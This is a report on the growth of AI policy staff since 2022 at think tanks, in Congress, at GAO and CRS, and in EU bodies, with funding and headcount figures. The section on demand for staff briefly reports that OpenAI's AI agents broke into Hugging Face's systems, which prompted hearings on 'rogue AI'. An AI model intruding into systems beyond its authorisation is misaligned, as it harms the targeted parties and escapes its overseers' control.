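# The growth of the AI policy workforce in think tanks, legislatures and the EU AI Office since 2022

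## The AI policy workforce and its size before ChatGPT

The AI policy workforce consists of people paid to research, draft, advise on or enforce public policy on artificial intelligence, excluding companies' lobbying teams. It was small when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Since then, think tanks have opened AI programs, fellowships have sent technologists into the US Congress and federal agencies, and the European Union has staffed an office to enforce its AI Act. Nobody keeps a register of these people, so estimates of their number depend heavily on whom they include and how they count people who work on AI only part of the time.

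### Who belongs to it

Think-tank researchers write analyses and proposals. Legislative staff turn some of those proposals into bills and prepare members for hearings. Fellows do similar work for a limited term, and an outside program usually pays them or arranges their pay. Regulators and other officials write the detailed rules and check whether companies obey them. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide for job seekers from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, sorts American employers into the White House, the federal agencies, Congress, the state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. The definition used here includes lobbyists for advocacy groups but not lobbyists for companies.

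That exclusion leaves out a lot of people. Six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026). With 535 members, that comes to roughly 357 lobbyists, though they also work on tax, antitrust and other issues.

The definition also excludes technical safety researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, even when a charity employs them. This distinction is hard to apply inside government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models and develops ways to measure their abilities. Its engineers belong to the policy workforce because they do technical work to inform policy, but a count of technical researchers could fairly include them too.

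### Headcount and full-time equivalents

Headcount is the number of people employed, regardless of how much of their time they spend on AI. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time. If ten people each spend a fifth of their time on AI, the headcount is ten and the total is two FTEs.

The two measures can differ widely in legislatures. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that, as of October 2026, no aide on the personal staff of a member of the House of Representatives appeared to work only on AI. Representative Moran, a Texas Republican, told Irwin that every other office has someone who handles AI when it comes up, alongside other subjects. If each of the 435 offices had one such aide, who spent 5% of the week on AI, the House would have 435 people working on AI policy, or about 22 FTEs. The 5% is invented for this example,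 and nobody seems to have measured the true share.

Think-tank figures can mislead for a similar reason. A center's staff page lists everyone who works there, and many centers known for AI also study other technologies.

### Catastrophic risk and the other subjects of AI policy

Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI contributes to mass death or a lasting loss of human control. This could, for example, happen through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

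California has written a different definition into law. Its Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of the models that require the most computation. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys or damages property worth over $1 billion. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Fifty-one serious injuries would meet the harm threshold, though they would fall far short of mass death. A gradual loss of human control with no single incident would not meet it. The statute also exempts lawful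 activity of the federal government.

Most AI policy work deals with subjects other than catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, contrasts the statute's focus on catastrophic risk with bias, misinformation and privacy. Other staff work on copyright in training data, job losses, children's safety with chatbots, economic and military competition with China, the armed forces' own use of AI, and getting businesses and public bodies to adopt the technology.

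Congress spreads these subjects across many committees. According to a second guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, the Senate Commerce Committee handles research, standards and competition with China, while the Senate Judiciary Committee handles deepfakes, algorithmic bias and safety. A House Judiciary subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name deals mostly with copyright and patents. The Armed Services committees oversee autonomous weapons and military procurement. An aide to any of these committees may work on AI policy without ever working on catastrophic risk.

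Sorting people by subject is harder than such a list suggests, because one law can serve several purposes. Export controls on advanced chips slow China's military and commercial progress, and some supporters also want them to limit who can build dangerous systems. Similarly, 80,000 Hours suggests liability rules to readers who worry about catastrophic misuse, while Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, defended liability in September 2026 as an ordinary principle of American law, under which whoever causes damage pays for it. A lawyer drafting a liability bill could be working on consumer protection, catastrophic risk or both, and you would not be able to tell which from the job title.

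### What existed at the end of 2022

TechCongress, the oldest of the four best-documented institutions, is a fellowship that places computer scientists and engineers with members and committees of Congress. It launched in late 2015, and its first class had two people, according to TechCongress' *Meet the Fellows!* (2016). By 2023 it reported 75 placements since 2016, according to InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*. That total covers about seven years, so far fewer fellows were working at any one time. Not all fellows worked on AI. TechCongress' *About Us* lists their achievements, which include changes to defense procurement, a law on open government data and help with a House report on technology monopolies.

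Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 out of earlier research groups at Yale (2016) and Oxford (2017). It began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. It mainly studies the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, including more extreme dangers in the future, but it also supports research on unemployment, inequality and privacy.

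The Ada Lovelace Institute in London started in the same year with a different agenda. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, committed £5 million over five years to set it up. The foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute* lists four objectives for 2025–28, which are mainly about how AI affects people and public services and who gains power from it. One of the four concerns incentives for managing AI risks, so it would be wrong to count all the staff as working only on AI's social effects.

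The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in Washington in early 2019. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy provided $55 million over five years (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019). Georgetown's announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, called it the largest center in the United States on AI and policy. By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. The staff count covers the whole center, which studies emerging technologies in general.

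If the largest American center had about 50 people, think tanks probably employed hundreds of AI policy staff in 2022. One rough estimate from that year put the non-technical staff of AI safety organizations at about 100 full-time equivalents.

Before ChatGPT's release, no government had opened an institute to test advanced AI models. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the AI Office that now enforces part of it did not yet exist. Congress had lost its in-house technology advisers when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. House committees employed 1,947 people on all subjects in 1994 and 1,178 in 2022, according to Congressional Research Service figures compiled in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, they employed 1,170.

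Those committees could still do serious work on technology. Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist and aide from 2020 to 2023, cites the drafting of a national privacy bill in 2022 and the House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, in which staff gathered almost 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people over 16 months. Competition and privacy were the main technology subjects of the time, and the people available to Congress when AI arrived were those who knew these subjects.

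### What raised the demand for staff

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. From September to December, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where executives, academics and advocates briefed senators. In 2024, Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards. Congress has done little to follow up, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

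The executive branch moved faster. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave federal agencies a long list of AI tasks with deadlines and directed them to recruit people who could do the work. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, removing the mandate for much of that work.

In Europe, the demand for AI policy staff came from a statute, the EU AI Act, which is harder to withdraw. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Negotiators agreed on such rules in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the rules began to apply to new general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers such as loss of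 control or help with weapons. The Commission therefore needs staff who can judge the quality of these assessments.

California's law creates similar work on a smaller scale. According to the text in AGORA, the state's Office of Emergency Services must run a system for reporting critical safety incidents and, from 2027, produce an annual report. It must also receive confidential summaries of the largest developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

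In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 3 August the House cybersecurity panel had asked Altman for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*, 2026). On 10 September Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Altman declined to appear (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

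Letters and hearings take up existing staff's time but do not add staff. Max Moran in September and Lenhart in November both described a shortage of expertise in Congress and called on it to rebuild that expertise. Representative Moran's plan to hire an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027 would add one position.

### How the channels connect

CSET's early years show the usual route into government. A donor funded the think tank, which hired and trained researchers, and within about two years former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and in Congress. Open Philanthropy then added $42 million, bringing CSET's total funding for 2019–2025 to more than $100 million. GovAI also runs fellowships, and its alumni have moved into government and other think tanks, including CSET. Some have gone to OpenAI,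 Anthropic and DeepMind, and those who joined a company's lobbying team no longer count as part of the workforce as defined here.

Fellowships offer a shorter route into AI policy work. TechCongress places fellows only in Congress, while the Horizon Fellowship also places them in federal agencies and think tanks, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a forum post about open applications. Fellows appeal to host offices because they provide extra help at little or no cost to the office's budget.

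Permanent government jobs depend on public money and on elections. Committee staff supply most of the technical knowledge in the House, and the majority party hires most of them, as Irwin notes. Democrats are expected to take over the House in January 2027 and would then hire most of the next committee staff. New administrations draw political appointees from think tanks that share their views, and 80,000 Hours describes junior researchers who follow a senior colleague into government.

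This movement makes double counting easy. In 2021 some of CSET's current staff were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch. A researcher in that position could be counted three times, on the think tank's staff list, in the fellowship's total and among a Senate office's aides.

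## How think tanks built AI programs

Think tanks added AI posts in three ways. Large institutions opened AI centers, founders started new institutes that work mainly on AI, and advocacy groups hired researchers to turn their demands into detailed policy. Organizations usually launch a program with a press release, a director and a donation, but they rarely give a staff count. Some of the staff were already doing the same work under an earlier program name.

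### RAND, from the first gift to the current center

RAND, a nonprofit research organization, has advised the US military since the 1940s. Its president, Jason Matheny, founded CSET before moving to the White House and then to RAND. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend as Matheny saw fit. He chose to spend it on a training program in technology policy and a research fund, according to the grant notice *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money.

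Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed the executive order that RAND staff had helped prepare. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that this money also went to RAND's graduate school and a new center on China. In 2024, the funder gave $2.5 million more for training and research. In August of that year it added $6 million, all of which Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. The four gifts total $24.5 million, but only the last went entirely to TASP.

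On 1 October 2025 RAND merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The merger itself created no posts, but it put pandemic researchers into a center with AI in its name, so anyone who counts all of CAST's staff as AI staff now includes them. The reports RAND presented when it announced the merger include one on respirators, air cleaning and safe zones for three kinds of catastrophic pandemic, and another on how the US grid could supply enough power for data centers by 2030.

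Most of CAST's eight research areas concern AI, including the security of advanced models, their use in biology, their energy needs and the computing power behind them. RAND describes the two that concern only biology as resilience to biological disasters and "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger all humans, animals and plants. CAST's director, Sella Nevo, who came from Google, considers cyberattacks the most imminent danger from AI. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo highlights recommendations for data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. CAST also works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to test models for biological risk. Another center in the same division studies the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed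 Vice President and Director* (2026).

CAST appears to have at least about 20 people. RAND names eight leaders on CAST's staff page, three of whom run operations, and it advertised for a head of the AI security portfolio to lead two teams with 15 or more researchers between them. The total is probably well above 20, since these figures leave out the policy and biology teams. That total would be a headcount rather than a number of full-time equivalents, because CAST draws on graduate students and researchers from across RAND, and most people can choose to work for it part-time.

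Many of the posts are also temporary. RAND advertised a research lead position on AI security policy, renewable for one more year, with longer employment possible after that. RAND's fellows typically stay six months and can renew for up to three years, according to *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a listing on an effective altruism website.

### CSIS, CNAS, Carnegie and Brookings

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington security think tank, launched its Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies on 3 April 2023. The software entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani, a CSIS trustee, committed $5 million. CSIS appointed Gregory Allen as founding director to lead the center and recruit its staff (CSIS 2023). Allen had joined CSIS from the Defense Department in 2022, so the only person named to run the center at launch was already an employee.

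Schumer presented his plans for AI legislation at CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center on 21 June 2023, two weeks after CSIS named a deputy director for it. The center covers national security, geopolitics, economic competitiveness and global governance. Its work can lean toward defense, and its publications from spring 2026 include studies of Russian and Iranian drones. Allen left in 2026, and Aalok Mehta, a former House appropriations staffer, now directs the center.

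In 2026, CSIS was again looking for a deputy director for its AI center, at a salary of $100,000 to $200,000. *Deputy Director & Senior Fellow*, the CSIS job notice, says the new deputy would oversee work on AI's effects on jobs. The post dates from 2023, so filling it may well not increase the center's staff. The notice lists about 200 staff across CSIS, including more than 120 analysts, but gives no figure for the AI center.

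The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also in Washington, started earlier, announcing a multi-year project on AI safety and stability on 17 August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT's release (CNAS, 2022). CNAS worried that armed forces would adopt AI systems that fail in unexpected ways, and that competition between those forces would make crises harder to control. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*, the project drew on five existing CNAS programs, including those on defense and Indo-Pacific security.

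Before its 2022 project, CNAS already had an AI initiative, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, that covered crisis stability and the security side of AI safety. By December 2025 the 2022 project had become the "Security and Stability" initiative, which involved much the same programs. The British and American governments dropped "safety" from the names of their own AI institutes that year. CNAS also publishes work under the heading *AI Policy Lab*, including an index of countries' efforts to build their own AI. Counting each name as a new team could mean counting the same researchers four times.

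The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Brookings Institution both had people working on AI before ChatGPT. In 2022 Open Philanthropy funded one fellow at each, Hadrien Pouget at Carnegie and Siddarth Srinivasan at Brookings. Carnegie does much of its AI work in a program on technology and international affairs. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group whose 2025 report on advanced AI informed California's Senate Bill 53.

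Brookings has an initiative on AI and emerging technology and works with a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, on a forum where governments discuss AI. Its scholars write about jobs, competition, privacy and elections as well as AI. At think tanks like these, the growth since 2022 has come partly from existing scholars taking up AI, which may raise the FTEs on AI without changing the headcount.

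### IAPS and other specialist institutes

Rethink Priorities, a research charity that studies how to do the most good with limited resources, launched the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2023. It wanted IAPS to reduce risks from the most advanced AI systems and bring more people into the field (Rethink Priorities, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*). Some of IAPS's people had worked on AI at Rethink Priorities, including Renan Araujo, who managed research on AI and other technologies there and now runs the IAPS fellowship.

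Open Philanthropy supported IAPS in January 2024 and again in April, when it gave $828,049. A separate Open Philanthropy notice lists a grant of $2,916,898 for salaries, operations and researcher development. In October 2024 IAPS hired Jenny Marron, formerly of the National Security Council and the State Department. She later became executive director, and co-founder Peter Wildeford moved to a strategy role. IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* also lists three promotions made at the same time.

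In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) reported ten new staff across research, policy and operations. This figure does not subtract staff who left. It also cannot be compared with IAPS's total staff, because the website shows only "some of our team".

IAPS has a narrower agenda than RAND. Its researchers have studied the smuggling of AI chips into China, data center security, the governance of AI agents and ways to give defenders early access to AI tools for cybersecurity. In Congress, the Chip Security Act used IAPS research on verifying where chips are, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act used its research on rewarding whistleblowers. As with export controls in general, you cannot tell from the bills whether lawmakers had China or catastrophic risk in mind.

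The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is one of the few organizations with clear before-and-after staffing figures. Its core team grew by 40% during 2025, from 20 to 28 people, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. LawAI does legal research, advises governments and companies, and runs fellowships. Its director, Christoph Winter, gave the European AI Office legal advice on the code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act.

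The Institute for Progress in Washington is harder to classify. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded it at the start of 2022 to speed up scientific and industrial progress. It works on AI alongside immigration, biosecurity, science funding and the permits that delay construction, so counting all its staff as AI staff would be wrong, as it would be for CSIS. Much of its AI work concerns how to build data centers and power plants in the United States quickly and securely. It also hires people who worry about catastrophic risk, though this isn't evident from its mission.

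### Advocacy groups that hire researchers

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit advocacy group in San Francisco, received general support from Open Philanthropy in 2022. It became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. The Center's lobbying arm then co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 1047, which was stricter than the later SB 53. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

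It has since set up an institute for national security, with staff from Elon Musk's xAI. BriefGlance's *AI Safety's Power Play*, an article on a news aggregator, lists the institute's initial subjects as protecting advanced models from theft or tampering, testing AI for defense use and AI's effect on relations between states. CSET and RAND already study these questions. An advocacy group that wants to be heard at the Pentagon apparently needs the same kind of analysts and probably recruits them from the same small pool.

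Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, works mainly in Washington. It lobbies for safety and transparency rules, export controls on chips and protections for children, and it has campaigned against federal proposals to override state AI laws. Its policy analysts write briefs and comment on draft regulations, work similar to that of think-tank researchers. This report counts both the analysts and the group's lobbyists as part of the AI policy workforce.

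### Right-of-center think tanks

The Foundation for American Innovation, called Lincoln Network until 2023, has done the most of any group on the right to train people for AI policy. It works on AI, energy, competition with China and the government's own use of technology, and it runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also holds a yearly three-day workshop in Washington with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows also work in think tanks. The 2025 workshop had 42 participants. Some now work at or have ties to the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute, CSIS or the White House science office, according to Horizon's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). "Ties" can mean an unpaid affiliation, so this doesn't measure new jobs.

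Heritage's work on AI grew largely out of older concerns about the power of big technology companies, children's safety online and rivalry with China. The America First Policy Institute, which veterans of the first Trump administration founded in 2021, works on American leadership in AI, energy for data centers and the protection of children. The Abundance Institute, which opened in Utah in 2024, argues against broad regulation of AI and for more energy production. Neil Chilson, formerly chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, heads its AI policy work.

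These groups disagree about regulation, especially about whether states should be free to pass their own AI laws. They add more to the workforce than one might expect from their number, because a think tank that loses staff to a Republican administration has to replace them.

### Britain and continental Europe

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London advises the British government on extreme risks from AI and biology and on how the state prepares for disasters. Three of its people worked with three RAND researchers on an index of AI tools for biology, according to RAND. They looked at more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries, chose 57 for detailed study and marked 13 as a high priority for safeguards.

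The Future Society, which began at Harvard in 2014, now has people in Brussels, Berlin, Paris and Washington. The AI Act created a lot of work for it. Three fellows from the first IAPS class joined The Future Society after October 2024, two to work on the code of practice and one to work on the Paris AI summit. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that started in 2023, rates how well AI companies manage risk and contributes to technical standards.

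Two other groups have wider agendas. interface, a Berlin think tank called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung until 2024, covers AI, semiconductors and cybersecurity. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels also studies brain technology and climate engineering. Its advanced AI staff include a director, Max Reddel, and at least one policy researcher, Alex Petropoulos. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, the two urged the Commission to look outside its own staff for a lead scientific adviser.

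### Training fellowships

Several think tanks train people who do not yet work in AI policy. IAPS fellows spend two weeks together in Washington and then ten weeks on a project with a mentor, either research or practical work such as organizing policy workshops. For spring 2027, IAPS offers $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 for those who work from Washington or London. Applicants complete a written task, a recorded interview and a live interview, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

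IAPS's first class, in 2024, had 12 fellows. In 2025 IAPS chose 29 from more than 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. The 2026 class has 28, and IAPS expects to take up to 45 in 2027. LawAI's research fellowship received 9.5 times as many applications in 2025 as in 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists had over 3,700 applicants for a policy fellowship, according to its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The same person can apply to all three, so adding up the applications could count some people more than once, but the figures suggest that places, mentors and money limit the field more than interest does.

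A fellowship adds less labor than its class size implies. Twenty-nine people working for three months provide the equivalent of about seven full-time workers over a year, or about nine if half of them stay eight weeks longer. More than half of a recent class extended their fellowships by four to 12 weeks. Some fellows are already in the AI policy workforce. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists an official from the UK AI Security Institute, an Australian civil servant who helped set up that country's institute, and a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies.

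Where fellows go next matters most in the long run. IAPS followed up on its first 12 fellows. Besides the three at The Future Society, one took a post at GovAI and another planned to join the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. One went to Microsoft, and two stayed with their existing employers, the US cybersecurity agency and the UN disarmament office. Tao Burga became a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress and also planned work with New York University and CNAS.

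### What the staff counts cover

| Organization and group counted | 2022 | Latest count | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, whole center | | More than 50 | CSET | 2021 |
| RAND CAST, leaders only | | 8 | RAND | Undated, after the 2025 merger |
| RAND CAST, two AI security teams | | 15 or more | RAND | Undated, after the 2025 merger |
| CSIS, all subjects | | About 200 | CSIS | 2026 |
| CSIS, AI center | | | | |
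| IAPS, staff | | | | |
| IAPS, fellows | | 28 | IAPS | 2026 |
| LawAI, core team | | 28 | LawAI | 2025 |

An empty cell means the count is missing, not zero. CNAS, Carnegie and Brookings have no row because their AI researchers are spread across several programs. Outside estimates exist for some of the smaller groups. One gave The Future Society 18 FTEs in 2025, SaferAI 14 and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience five, but its compiler partly guessed how much of each group's work concerned AI safety.

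The table is not enough to estimate a growth rate for think tanks as a whole. LawAI's rise from 20 to 28 covers only one year at one institute, which chose to publish this favorable result.

### Moves between employers, and closures

Even a new hire may add nobody to the workforce if that person already worked in the field. CNAS (2025) announced three new staff in December 2025, of whom only Liam Epstein came straight from university. Daniel Remler had led AI policy in a State Department office that no longer exists, so his hiring offset a loss in government. James Sanders came from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. His move still added one person if Epoch AI replaced him with a newcomer, but confirming that would require tracing who filled his old job. RAND likewise hired Kyle Kilian, who had worked at two smaller groups concerned with AI risk.

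Some groups have closed. The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in 2023 to lobby Congress for binding safety rules, and in 2024 it published a model bill that would have required permits for the most advanced systems. It ran out of money in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that donors funded too much research and too little advocacy. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI had begun, in April 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California wound down most of its technical research that year and turned to public advocacy and policy, which added to the policy workforce.

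Posts can also disappear without any closure. The Federation of American Scientists advertised for a manager of AI safety policy on a one-year term (*Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*). If the money has run out when such a term ends, the post ends without a press release.

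## Where legislatures get their AI expertise

A member of Congress who wants to know whether Chinese buyers could evade a proposed control on AI chips usually first asks an aide in their personal office. The aide may then ask committee staff, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) or the Government Accountability Office (GAO). CRS and GAO are legislative support agencies, nonpartisan research bodies that work for the whole of Congress.

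### Personal offices and committees

A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four temporary or part-time ones. Many of them answer constituents, run the schedule or deal with the press. The few who work on legislation each cover several subjects. Congress appropriated about $774 million for House members' offices in fiscal year 2022 and $810 million in 2023. The 2023 amount works out to roughly $1.8 million per office, which pays for travel, mail and district rent as well as staff.

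Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation hears from aides whose bosses want to do something on AI but have given them no other direction, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. He thinks that Congress in general lacks technical talent and that Republicans lack it most.

Some members of Congress know the field themselves. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, began studying machine learning at a local university while in office. Members rarely have such knowledge of everything they vote on. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), a press release from Beyer's office, Sean Casten of Illinois says he is confident judging energy technologies but claims no such expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives.

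Committee staff specialize more, but members who don't sit on the committee have less claim on their time. House committee staffs did not grow in 2023, the first year of intense interest in AI, though some existing staff may have taken up the subject, as scholars at some think tanks did.

Congress's total budget has grown faster than its committee staff. It rose from $5.9 billion in fiscal 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2026, an increase of about 9% after inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The total is a poor measure of expertise because it also covers the Capitol Police, the buildings and the Library of Congress. For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut spending, excluding the Senate's own share, by 1.7%.

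### The Congressional Research Service

Any member of Congress or aide can ask the Congressional Research Service (CRS) a question and get a confidential answer. CRS also publishes reports. Its analysts explain options without recommending one. On chip exports, for example, they could describe the controls already in force, the legal authority behind them and how earlier controls worked.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) employs about 596 people across all subjects and answers about 75,000 individual requests a year, according to an undated, unofficial budget hearing summary from Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. CRS does not appear to publish a count of its AI specialists, and they would be hard to count because lawyers, defense analysts and trade analysts there all write about AI.

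Congress gave the Congressional Research Service (CRS) about $129 million for fiscal 2022 and $136 million for fiscal 2024. The acting head of its parent body, the Library of Congress, told a House subcommittee that the Library's budget has been flat since then (Newlen, 2026). Salaries and benefits take 94% of CRS's money, so under a flat budget every pay rise leaves less money to hire new analysts.

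The Congressional Research Service (CRS) asked for an additional $3.5 million, including $1.6 million for about five specialists in AI and data analysis and for subscriptions to AI services. The Library of Congress also wanted $5.4 million for a platform for developing AI models, partly to analyze legislative data for CRS (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says*, 2026). These specialists would help CRS use AI in its own work, but they wouldn't necessarily be able to tell a senator whether a company's safety tests are any good.

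Experts at the House AI Center, which opened in 2024, help House staff build software for their offices, according to First Branch Forecast's *Pipelines and Plans*, a newsletter on how Congress works, so a count of the AI policy workforce should leave them out.

### GAO's science and technology team

GAO, which mainly audits federal programs, created a team for science, technology assessment and analytics in January 2019. It planned to expand the team to 70 people that year and to as many as 140 within a few years, according to *Building Capacity in Science & Technology* (2019). The team had 49 staff in fiscal 2019 and 129 in July 2022 (GAO, 2022). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025. If the team reached that size, it grew by 126 people in six years, 80 of them before ChatGPT's release.

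An office that needs an answer quickly can ask GAO for a consultation. GAO gave more than 90 consultations on science and technology in 2024, including reviews of draft bills, some within 24 hours. A technology assessment takes much longer. For an assessment, GAO staff consult outside experts, explain what a technology can do and set out policy options.

*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by GAO's acting head (Brown, 2026), lists 44 technology assessments that GAO has published or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in the title, on subjects such as drug development, cybersecurity and the training of generative models. The rest deal with fusion energy, wind power, vaccines and other subjects. If staff time were divided equally among the assessments, about 32 of the team's 175 people would be working on AI. This estimate is crude because the team also gives consultations, audits agencies and writes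 two-page summaries, and some of that work concerns AI.

The team may well have shrunk since the projection. GAO's appropriation stayed at $811.9 million in fiscal 2025 and 2026, while its total staff fell from 3,556 full-time equivalents to 3,353. GAO expects 3,210 in fiscal 2027 even if it gets the 5.9% increase it has requested.

GAO came close to much deeper cuts. It had asked for $933 million for fiscal 2026, MeriTalk reported, but in June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut its budget by about half. Officials feared that this would eliminate around 2,200 jobs and could end technology assessment, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*. The center campaigns for a separate technology office, so the episode suited its argument. Congress did not adopt the cut, but in May 2026 the House committee voted 33 to 27 against an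 amendment to give GAO more money.

| Body | Earlier staff figure | Latest staff figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committees, all subjects | 1,178 (2022) | 1,170 (2023) | CRS, compiled by Lenhart |
| CRS, all subjects | | About 596 (undated) | Citizen Portal |
| GAO, all subjects, FTEs | 3,556 (fiscal 2025) | 3,353 (fiscal 2026) | Brown |
| GAO science and technology team | 129 (July 2022) | 175 (projected for 2025) | GAO |

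None of these rows counts AI staff alone.

### Task forces and caucuses

The House has also set up groups of members to work on AI. In February 2024 the Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed 12 members to a task force led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force published a report with 89 recommendations that December and then ended. The leaders announced no budget or staff positions for it, and the members' and committees' existing aides seem to have done most of the work.

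On 19 November 2026 George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who plans to hire an AI fellow. It has 26 other founding members, seven of them Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers the number of Republicans notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. Obernolte, Lieu and Beyer all served on the 2024 task force, so the two groups share members.

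The caucus plans to brief members and staff after serious AI incidents, connect offices with outside experts and give members who sit on none of the relevant committees a say in legislation. Whitesides' office described these plans in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) but announced no staff posts. House rules bar an ordinary caucus from hiring staff, although a few large, long-established ones can pool members' allowances to pay for shared aides. The co-chairs' existing aides will probably organize the briefings.

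Congress could also get AI expertise from a commission, which it usually funds to hire staff for a limited time. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. That commission had about 80 staff and closed in 2004. Congress has already had a commission on AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which ran from 2018 to 2021.

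### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1974–1995

Congress once had a permanent office for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created by law in 1972 and which began work in 1974. Committee leaders requested studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, approved them. OTA's staff then brought together experts and interested groups who disagreed with one another. The reports compared options without recommending one. OTA produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests.

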